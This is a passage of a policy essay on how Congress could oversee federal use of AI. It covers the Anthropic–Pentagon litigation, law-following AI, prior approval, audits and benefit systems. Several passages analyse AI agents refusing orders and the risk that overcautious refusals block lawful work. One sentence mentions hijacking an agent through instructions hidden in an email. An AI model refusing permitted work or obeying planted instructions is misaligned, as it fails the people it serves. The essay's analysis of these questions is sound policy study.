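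Anthropic separately challenged the designation under the second law, but the D.C. Circuit upheld it by 2 votes to 1 on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority didn't dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that the second law doesn't require one. The dissenting judge thought the law does require a bad motive.

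The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems, although the ruling doesn't stop other agencies from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

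Both courts decided only how the government may treat a supplier, not whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Without a law from Congress, a company set the limits in its terms of service, and a Cabinet secretary could look for a supplier that set none. Hegseth has a point that nobody elected Anthropic's executives, but "any lawful use" lets his own department's lawyers decide much of what is lawful. Even the Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are in a directive that, as Forethought notes, the department could withdraw at any time.

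### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Congress could require agencies to use law-following AI, designed to refuse unlawful actions even when its user orders them. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) call AI agents without this constraint "AI henchmen" and argue that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

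A law-following agent would refuse an unlawful order, such as an order to hack a senator's email. It would also refuse to carry out a lawful order by unlawful means. If an official told it to find a fugitive, it could search public records but could not break into his sister's phone. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal builds on the law of agency, which expects people who act for others to obey the law themselves.

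O'Keefe and colleagues want an AI agent to read the laws as lawyers do, whereas earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. The agent would find the relevant laws, check for recent changes, work out whether an action would break them and consult a human lawyer in hard cases. It could judge legality by predicting what a court would decide. According to the workshop report, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while its o3 model earned several A+ grades in spring 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so knowledge of the law is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

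Disputed law is a harder problem. Two judges on the D.C. Circuit read the supply chain law one way and the third read it another way, so an agent that Hegseth had asked to draft the designation would have had to choose between the readings. An agent that refused whenever it had doubts would hold up a lot of lawful work. If it refused only when it was certain an order was illegal, officials could persuade it to do almost anything with a clever argument. A sensible rule would depend on the harm, so that an agent unsure of the law might still send a letter but would stop and ask before helping with an arrest.

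Some laws also fit AI badly. Many crimes depend on intent, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that courts can't easily apply that concept to software. It adds that some actions that are harmless when people take them become harmful when AI takes them much faster and on a much larger scale.

Official legal advice could be biased too. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel tells the executive branch what the law allows, and Lawfare warns that presidents increasingly use its opinions to shield dubious actions. If agents had to accept those opinions, a president could overcome an agent's refusal by getting the office to write a new one. Having agents predict how courts would rule would be somewhat safer. But many secret programmes never reach a judge, and Rozenshtein notes that courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies, so an agent that predicted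 rulings accurately might approve nearly any emergency order. Congress could at least forbid agents to rely on Office of Legal Counsel opinions that its committees haven't seen.

O'Keefe concedes that an AI agent that obeys the law perfectly can still exploit loopholes, because using them is legal. If the law let an agency buy Americans' location data and track them with it, a law-following agent would do so. Amodei was worried about this kind of surveillance.

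After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a vendor that built legal refusals into a model without being asked might fear the same treatment as Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. A law that required those refusals would protect the vendor, and commanders would know to expect them.

### O'Keefe's approval rule

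Because no law can anticipate every choice in designing an AI system, O'Keefe proposed in May 2026 that Congress also approve particular systems before agencies use them. Under this rule, known as prior approval:

1. Congress lists the protected uses. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country.
2. A law forbids agencies to use AI for those purposes unless Congress has authorised it.
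3. The same law exempts narrow AI, such as a program that does one limited task, and lets agencies develop and test other systems. Congress pays generously for prototypes, so that vendors take part despite the risk of rejection.
4. The president submits a specific deployment. The proposal describes the models, safeguards, test results, authorised users, permitted purposes and future changes that wouldn't need fresh approval.
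5. Congress negotiates, amends the proposal and passes it as an ordinary law. The ban still applies to every other system.
6. Officials who wilfully break the ban face civil and criminal penalties, as do vendors who wilfully help them.

Because of *Chadha*, a committee couldn't grant the approval by itself.

O'Keefe compares this with the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. The Senate has no time to vet every civil servant, so it vets the people at the top. If a few AI systems come to do most of a department's work, their design could matter as much as the choice of the department's head. Senators could also judge qualities hard to define in law, such as how a system behaves in morally grey areas, much as they judge a nominee's character. But approval would be harder to get than the comparison suggests, because it needs the House as well as the Senate, while a confirmation needs only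 a Senate vote.

His second comparison is the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars the regular military from enforcing the law at home unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Like his proposal, it sets a ban and lets Congress make exceptions.

The penalties resemble those in the Antideficiency Act, which forbids federal employees to spend more than Congress has provided. Nobody appears ever to have been convicted under that act, which makes it a discouraging model. The Justice Department, which the president controls, would have to bring the cases. The penalties might deter vendors more, because their lawyers would have to consider whether a later administration might prosecute.

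### One system, from prototype to penalty

O'Keefe imagines an AI system that searches for possible crimes by combining purchased data, intelligence, security camera footage and records such as mortgage applications. It then obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. Such a system could probably find thousands of crimes that investigators had missed. A malicious government could also use it to target opponents and spare allies, and defendants find it very hard to prove that prosecutors singled them out.

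Suppose the FBI wants such a system. It builds a prototype and runs it on closed cases under the testing exemption. The exemption should end as soon as a result affects a real person, because otherwise the FBI could call years of investigations a test. The FBI briefs the judiciary committees, and they ask it to check whether the system treats both parties' supporters alike.

The president then submits the proposal. In this invented example, the prototype found 90% of known mortgage frauds but also flagged 2% of honest applicants. If the FBI ran it on 10 million honest applicants, it would flag 200,000 of them. Congress might respond by amending the proposal to:

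- limit the system to mortgage fraud in three states
- remove the intelligence files and camera footage
- require an FBI agent to read the evidence before anyone asks for a warrant
- have an AI auditor check for political targeting every three months
- end the approval after two years.

Both chambers pass the amended bill, and the president signs it. The FBI may then fix faults in the system and improve its security without going back to Congress, but it may not add data or use the system to look for other crimes.

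Six months later, an official asks the vendor to adapt the system to identify the organisers of a protest. Today, much would depend on whether the official's superiors objected. Under the approval law, the official and the vendor would both risk prosecution. O'Keefe suggests that in very risky cases any breach of the safeguards could cancel the whole approval. That would deter misuse but also give colleagues a reason to hide a breach to avoid losing the system. Suspending the system until the inspector general had investigated would be less likely to encourage a cover-up.

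Congress could also bar courts from admitting evidence that came from an unapproved system, as federal law already does for illegal wiretaps. This sanction wouldn't need a willing prosecutor, and it would give defence lawyers a reason to look for violations. It wouldn't help people whom the FBI watched but never charged.

### Would approval block good systems too?

O'Keefe accepts that a gridlocked, polarised Congress might reject or delay AI that would help the public. He answers that an automated executive branch without stronger oversight would be disastrous, and that early Congresses controlled details as small as soldiers' daily rations. The precedent is weak because those Congresses oversaw a tiny government. It shows that Congress has the authority to decide such details, but not that it could decide them in time.

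A broad rule would also probably require more approvals than Congress could handle. Congress passed fewer than 300 laws on all subjects in 2023 and 2024 combined, while civilian agencies reported 445 high-impact AI uses for 2025 alone. Prior approval could work only for a short list of uses, and O'Keefe does want to exempt most of the government's work.

Even a short list could stall in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes there to end debate, so 41 senators could block a system that everyone else supported. They might do so for unrelated reasons, as when Democrats held up surveillance powers largely over the choice of an acting intelligence chief. Congress could guarantee each proposal a simple-majority vote within a set period, such as 90 days. But a president whose party controlled both chambers could then win quick approval for almost anything, including all lawful uses of AI by the FBI.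 Congress should therefore allow the quick vote only for a named system with a fixed list of purposes and an expiry date. A later Congress could repeal that condition, but it would have to do so openly.

A more serious obstacle is that the president can veto the law creating the approval rule, and the incoming Democratic majorities are too small to override a veto. O'Keefe's proposal offers no way to overcome this. Supporters could put the rule into a bill that the president needs, or wait for a scandal like the one that led to the surveillance law of 1978. If the rule became law, the veto would no longer help the president, because vetoing an approval would only keep the AI switched off.

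Agencies could also try to avoid needing approval by claiming that their AI falls outside the definition of high-risk use, as some have done with the "principal basis" test for high-impact AI. An agency could call an investigation "fraud prevention", or buy leads from a company that runs the AI. A good definition would cover any AI that helps choose whom the government investigates, no matter who operates it or whether a person approves the result.

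The exemption for narrow AI is harder to defend. O'Keefe argues that narrow systems are unlikely to replace enough civil servants to be destabilising. His argument addresses the loss of people who might refuse an order, but not the danger of surveillance. A government could use a program that only recognises faces to identify everyone at a protest. Congress should base exemptions on whether a tool's use is harmless, not on whether the tool is narrow.

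Software changes far more often than laws do. O'Keefe would let Congress approve some kinds of change in advance, which would work for security fixes and better menus. Advance approval is harder for model replacements. According to Lin's order, Anthropic can't update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one. Requiring a new law for every replacement would leave agencies stuck with outdated models, but if no replacement needed one, the system Congress approved would soon no longer exist.

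A workable compromise would let an agency replace a model if the new one passed the same tests and Congress received the results 30 days before the switch. Congress would have to vote to approve a new source of data, a significant change to the agent's standing instructions, or a new power, such as applying for warrants without human review.

Rivals may not wait for Congress, either. Forethought worries about this, writing that protecting democracy matters only if "the democracy survives foreign competition". The argument for speed is weak for most of O'Keefe's list, since China gains little if the FBI waits three months for a fraud detector. It is much stronger for cyber defence, where an attack from abroad may pass through American computers and a delay of hours could matter. Congress could allow emergency use for 30 days and require a vote to continue it. The law should forbid the president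 from renewing the emergency alone, because many national emergencies have never ended.

### Cheaper ways to get a say

Congress has less demanding options, and they differ most in what happens when it does nothing.

| | If Congress does nothing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The agency can't use the AI | Useful systems wait too |
| Notice and wait | The agency starts when the waiting period ends | The president can veto a law that blocks it |
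| Sunset clause | The agency must stop on a fixed date | By then the agency may depend on the AI |
| Funding condition | The restriction usually ends with the year's funding | Congress must renew it every year |
| Defence bill term | Existing rules continue | It mostly reaches the military |

A notice requirement is the easiest of these to pass and to weaken. The first of the two supply chain laws required Hegseth to notify congressional committees before he excluded a supplier. He sent the letters as he made the designation, and Lin found that they didn't describe any less intrusive measures he had considered. An AI law should specify what a notice must contain and start the waiting period only when Congress receives a complete notice.

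A sunset clause lets an agency start using a useful system at once but requires Congress to vote later if the authority is to continue. It works best when the agency could manage without the AI. If the agency has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, members may feel they have to renew the authority no matter how the system has performed. Congress could reduce that pressure by requiring the agency to keep enough trained people to take over the work.

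For military AI, Congress's most realistic option is to set conditions in the annual defence bill. Forethought notes that Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year, which makes it easier to add new rules. It suggests limits that would make autonomous weapons harder to use against domestic opponents, such as requiring several people to authorise an attack, restricting where the weapons can operate and capping how much autonomous force one person can command. Congress could also turn the Pentagon's directive on these weapons into law, so a defence secretary couldn't withdraw it alone.

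Funding conditions are the closest Congress can get to prior approval without creating a permanent new system. If Congress denies money for a particular use of AI, an official who spends money on it anyway may violate the Antideficiency Act. The president can still veto the spending bill, but doing so over one restriction would risk shutting down agencies.

Congress could test prior approval by attaching such a condition to a single use of AI. For one year, it could deny the Justice Department money for AI agents that choose whom to investigate, except those it approves by name. Members would learn how many proposals arrived, how long each took to review and how agencies tried to get around the rule's definition of these agents. If the rule mostly blocked useful systems, Congress could let it expire.

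## What would good government use of AI require?

Limits on risky uses of AI don't help people when the government fails them because its technology is old. Caputo recalls that during the COVID-19 pandemic, unemployment benefit systems crashed and officials scrambled to find programmers who knew COBOL, a language from 1959. Federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on information technology, and GAO still considers how they buy and manage it high-risk.

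### The AI adoption gap

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob 2025), a Forethought essay, argues that slow government adoption of AI could become dangerous. If companies use advanced AI and the government doesn't, officials may fail to understand what the companies are doing or to respond to a crisis in time. Companies could also use AI to lobby more effectively, and an agency without its own experts would have to trust whatever its supplier said.

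A gap in the ability to use AI could also open between parts of the government. Vaintrob warns that those that learn to use AI well could handle more work and gradually take on more responsibility, without anyone planning it. She notes that the Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. Congress could easily fall behind.

She describes two bad outcomes. In one, which she calls state capacity collapse, the government never catches up and becomes largely ineffective. In the other, agencies stay slow until a crisis and then deploy powerful systems in a hurry, with few experts, little time for testing and perhaps only one or two suppliers to bargain with. Gradual adoption would let agencies learn from weaker systems first.

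To avoid both, Vaintrob wants agencies to hire more technical staff, organise their data and reuse one another's security approvals. She also wants them to test AI before using it in high-stakes work and to keep people ready to take over if it fails. In case the government stays slow anyway, she suggests preparing teams of outside experts who could join agencies in an emergency, and independent auditors who could do some of the government's work.

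Her evidence for the size of the gap is weaker than her argument. She reports that private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and that public-sector professionals used AI less than most Americans. The second comparison mixes two kinds of survey. One asked technology managers, including some in education and health care, whether their organisation had adopted generative AI. The other asked individuals whether they used it for work, which many people do without telling their employer.

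The 2026 figures from Brookings show that federal agencies have since sped up, but companies publish no comparable count, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed. Nearly 60% of the federal uses whose stage is known were still at the pilot stage or earlier, and contractors had worked on 72% of the uses in full operation.

The hiring figures support Vaintrob more clearly. In 2024 the government posted 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI skills, about 8% of its technical listings. From the start of 2025 to April 2026, it posted 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Agencies are therefore adopting AI faster while recruiting fewer people who can check it. This looks more like the start of her rushed scenario than the start of a collapse.

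Critics of the essay object that the government lacks the will to regulate AI more than it lacks the competence. They also fear that an agency that depends on AI will hesitate to restrict the companies that supply it. Vaintrob acknowledges that polarisation and selfish decisions matter too, and she suggests separating the officials who buy AI from those who regulate it. That would help when a single agency depends on a supplier, but less if the whole government relied on the same one. The critics also point out that she offers little evidence that gradual adoption is safer. Her reasoning is plausible, but agencies could adopt AI gradually and still learn nothing if nobody measured the results.

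A more capable government can also do more harm when a president misuses it, so the case for adopting AI depends on the quality of the plan for overseeing its use.

### The capability-accountability trap

Caputo traces the difficulty of overseeing expert agencies to the railways. In August 1871 a speeding locomotive hit a stationary train near Boston and killed 29 passengers. The railway was liable for negligence, but investigators found it had broken no law. Judges and part-time legislators couldn't work out safe practices or fair freight rates for a national network, so states created commissions of experts, and Congress created a federal one in 1887.

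Judges and legislators couldn't do the experts' work, so they also couldn't tell whether the experts did it well. Caputo calls this the capability-accountability trap. Governments need sophisticated agencies to handle complicated problems, but that sophistication makes the agencies harder for courts, Congress and voters to control. Overseers lose "scrutability", his word for how easily outsiders can understand a decision and identify who is responsible for it.

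Judges responded by checking procedure instead. By 1913 the Supreme Court asked whether the railway commission had held a proper hearing and had enough evidence, but not whether its decision was wise. As agencies grew, they handled far more cases than any court could examine. In the 1930s the Social Security Administration used punch cards to register 26 million workers in four months. Congress later required agencies to consult the public and explain their rules. During a 1984 case about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

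Each new procedure had a purpose, but the old ones stayed. In Caputo's example, a recent change to one number, the limit on fine particles in the air, took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation, where the law requires a "concise general statement." Unlike most people who breathe the air, a company with good lawyers can find its way through such a record and threaten to sue.

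Caputo thinks AI could help by making government easier to understand. Checking work generally takes less effort than doing it, and an agency can reuse an audit across many cases. AI can also explain decisions to the people they affect. People whose claims are refused now often get a form letter, but an AI system could tell them which medical evidence was missing and how to appeal. Correcting the system would also improve every later decision, whereas correcting one human examiner does little to change the others.

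These benefits depend on accurate explanations, so Caputo suggests checking each explanation against the case file and testing whether similar cases get similar results. He also recognises that an agency could slant the explanations it gives the public, so Congress would need tools that the agency doesn't control.

He expects AI to help most with decisions that follow fairly clear criteria, such as benefit claims. In technical rulemaking, AI could make the science easier to follow but couldn't answer questions that scientists can't. When officials have to choose between values, such as privacy and security, he wants AI to set out the options and leave the choice to people. Otherwise officials could present a political decision as a neutral calculation.

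Caputo says he would be wrong if the cost of auditing AI grew as fast as the complexity of the systems, because his proposals would then just add more paperwork.

### Three rules, applied to disability benefits

An agency that wanted to use an AI system to decide 100,000 disability claims a year would first have to compile what Caputo calls a Model and System Dossier. This file would explain which decisions the AI makes, where its data came from, how accurate it is for different groups and what went wrong when testers tried to fool it. It would also identify the officials responsible, record every change to the system and list anything the vendor keeps secret. A tool that only sorts email would need much less documentation.

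OMB's rules already require some of this, but the dossier would also become part of the official record behind each decision. A claimant who was denied could then argue in court that the agency never tested the system on people with her condition.

Caputo's next rule covers model updates. An agency can change who gets benefits by switching to a new model, without changing its written regulations. In this invented example, the old and new models approve the same number of claims.

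| Claimants | Claims | Approved by old model | Approved by new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 55 or over | 50,000 | 25,000 (50%) | 21,000 (42%) |
| Under 55 | 50,000 | 15,000 (30%) | 19,000 (38%) |
| All | 100,000 | 40,000 (40%) | 40,000 (40%) |

The older group would lose 4,000 approvals, but the overall approval rate would not show the change. This would probably count as a "material" change under Caputo's rule. A new model that relied on medical evidence instead of work history could also count, because claimants would need to send different documents. The agency would have to update the dossier, announce the change and explain its likely effects. If the change amounted to amending a regulation, the agency would also have to follow the usual amendment process, including public comment.

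Agencies and claimants would argue over what counts as material. Caputo suggests setting some thresholds in advance, but an agency could split one large change into ten small updates that each fall below the threshold. To prevent this, the agency should compare each new model with the last one it announced, not with the previous month's version.

Under the third rule, "deference to audit," judges reviewing a decision that involved AI would presume that the technical side was reasonable if the agency had completed its dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent confirmation that it met the audit standards. An agency that skipped this work would face closer scrutiny. A claimant could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as that a model trained on pre-pandemic claims is inaccurate for people with long COVID.

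This would give agencies a good reason to pay for audits, but a lot would depend on who did them. Caputo proposes combining audit units inside agencies with GAO and inspectors general, and adding a central review of the riskiest systems, possibly at OMB. If the president's appointees wrote the standards and chose the auditors, courts would be deferring to the administration's opinion of its own software.

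Courts that found a flaw in a system would also need to be careful about cancelling every decision it had made, because that could leave millions of people waiting, including many the flaw never affected. Caputo would often have courts let the decisions stand while the agency fixed the system, but might have them cancel the decisions if the system had systematically refused eligible people.

### Which parts would help Congress?

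Congress would get the most from the dossiers. A committee could use them to compare error rates across agencies and decide which official to call as a witness. But Caputo designed them mainly for the records that courts review, so Congress should also require agencies to send them to GAO and the relevant committees. The requirement should cover secret systems, whose classified dossiers would go to the intelligence and armed services committees.

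Notices of material changes would help both courts and Congress, because claimants would know what to challenge and congressional staff would know when to ask questions. Deference to audit directly helps only courts, and it would do little about secret surveillance, which rarely reaches them. Congress would benefit only if it could read the audits.

Caputo also proposes an AI tool for congressional staff, containing major rules and the records behind them. An aide could ask which assumptions make a rule's benefits exceed its costs, and how the result changes under different assumptions. The tool could also alert members when an agency starts to interpret an old law in a new way. Congress now often learns of these changes years later, from a lawsuit. GAO or the Congressional Research Service could run the tool.

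This would greatly reduce the resources needed for routine monitoring, but it would cover what agencies put in the rulemaking record, not what their AI agents do each day. Caputo concedes that it also wouldn't help if members preferred not to look.

### What have agencies measured?

Agencies have published little evidence about whether AI improves their decisions. Automation helped the VA cut its average claim processing time by more than 40%, which benefits veterans, but the VA's figures don't show whether its decisions also improved.

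Airport security is another partial success. Facial recognition has helped to shorten waits, according to Brookings, but a survey of more than 13,000 travellers found that their opinion of the security agency had improved because of better communication from its officers rather than shorter waits. The technology may have helped by giving officers more time to talk to people.

The failures are better documented because watchdogs investigated them. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the VA's clinical chat tools both let staff work faster before anyone had a reliable way to find the mistakes.

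An agency could measure an AI system's accuracy by having people independently decide some of the same cases. *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) recommends that experts review a share of cases without seeing the AI's answer. Reviewers who see the answer first may simply agree with it.

Suppose experts at the disability agency review 1,000 of its 60,000 refusals this way and would have approved 50. That suggests about 3,000 wrongful refusals a year. Experts also disagree with one another, so a second expert should decide the same cases to show how much of the difference comes from the AI.

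Cohen and colleagues would make agencies responsible for finding and correcting their own errors. An agency would report approval rates for different groups every month and examine most appeals together to make patterns easier to see. If it found the system gave too little weight to some kind of evidence, it would reprocess every affected case and reverse wrongful refusals automatically. People would get an apology and an explanation without appealing. Staff would help claimants through the process, and the agency's leaders would have to go through it themselves.

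They set aside the question of cost. Reprocessing old cases could be expensive, but AI should make it cheaper, and an agency that knows it will have to pay for mistakes has more reason to test the system first.

### Who should set the pace?

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, makes the case for moving fast under the president's direction. The institute, founded by former Trump officials, argues that agencies will fall behind companies and foreign rivals unless Congress removes the obstacles to hiring and buying. Most federal salaries stop at $195,200, while the median software engineer at a leading AI company earns more than $500,000. The Pentagon has to classify spending as research, procurement or maintenance, which can delay a software purchase for months because developers do all three at once.

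Some agencies are also postponing the use of AI agents because they lack clear security guidance. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in an ordinary email. The institute wants the government's standards agency to publish guidance that is stricter for intelligence work than for office tasks.

Many of these changes would be sensible under any president, and Vaintrob supports several of them. But the institute mostly wants Congress to give the executive branch more money and authority. Its requests include $50 million for Tech Force, a programme that brings technologists into agencies for a year or two, and $100 million for a reserve of part-time experts at the Pentagon. It also wants Congress to write the post of chief AI officer into law. Committees would then always have an official to question, but that official's main job would be to promote AI.

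Supporters of this approach can say that voters will judge the president by the results. That works for problems people notice, such as long queues and late payments, but less well for errors that only an audit would reveal.

Vaintrob, Caputo, and Cohen and colleagues instead want oversight to grow as agencies adopt AI. This doesn't have to mean many new rules. Vaintrob prefers a few strong safeguards that run automatically where possible, because she warns that agencies will drop burdensome ones in a crisis, just when they need them.

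A third view is that people should keep doing the government's coercive work, such as arrests, deportations and the use of force, however capable AI becomes. Nobody can undo a killing or give back months in detention. People can also refuse an unlawful order, as some South Korean officers did in 2024. Cohen and colleagues leave law enforcement and border control out of their proposals because they think very different considerations apply there.

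This view has drawbacks. Human officers make biased and careless decisions, and an AI system might make fewer. Keeping a person involved also achieves little if that person approves whatever the AI recommends. Caputo suggests requiring officials to give their own reasons in the highest-stakes cases and checking for reviewers who never disagree with the system. A rule for coercive work should go further and keep enough people in the job who understand an order and could refuse it.

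A government could use each of the three approaches in different areas. It could adopt AI quickly for weather forecasts, add audits as it automates benefits, and leave arrests to people. But a president who could decide alone which approach applies to each use might classify a list of people to arrest as routine office work. Congress should therefore define in law which kinds of use fall under each approach.

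### Conditions that Congress could test

Congress could also set conditions for every high-impact system that it or GAO can check. The numbers in this table are starting points.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| One named official is responsible | The official can explain the system's instructions and error rate to a committee without the vendor's help |
| The records are usable | Outside investigators choose 20 past decisions at random and can reconstruct at least 19 |
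| The agency knows how often the AI is wrong | Experts review a random sample every quarter without seeing the AI's answers |
| Corrections reach everyone affected | The agency reopens all affected cases within 90 days of confirming a fault |
| Overseers have equal tools | GAO and the inspector general can test the same model before the agency uses it on real cases |
| The agency can switch back | Staff handle every urgent case on time during a planned week without the AI |

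The VA's clinical chat tools would have failed the records test, because the department couldn't identify which notes the tools had helped write. Robodebt would have failed the accuracy test, because an expert who looked at someone's actual fortnightly pay would have seen that the debt was false.

To have tools equal to an agency's, GAO would need the same version of the model, enough computing power to run its tests and staff who know what to test, but not the agency's budget. Agencies could write GAO's access into their contracts so that the vendor couldn't later refuse it or charge extra. If agencies get better AI and their overseers don't, the capability-accountability trap will get worse.

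Switching back to human staff is probably the hardest condition to meet, because agencies often adopt AI to manage with fewer people. One solution is to have people decide a random 5% of cases without AI. An agency that once needed 1,000 caseworkers would need about 50 for this. They couldn't run the whole programme if the AI failed, but they could handle urgent claims and train others. Their decisions would also show whether the AI was still doing better than people.

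Congress could attach these conditions to an agency's funding. If a system failed a test, the agency could keep using it at its current scale while it fixed the problem, but couldn't expand it or dismiss the staff who could replace it. If the expert reviews showed that the system was refusing large numbers of eligible people, the agency would have to switch back.
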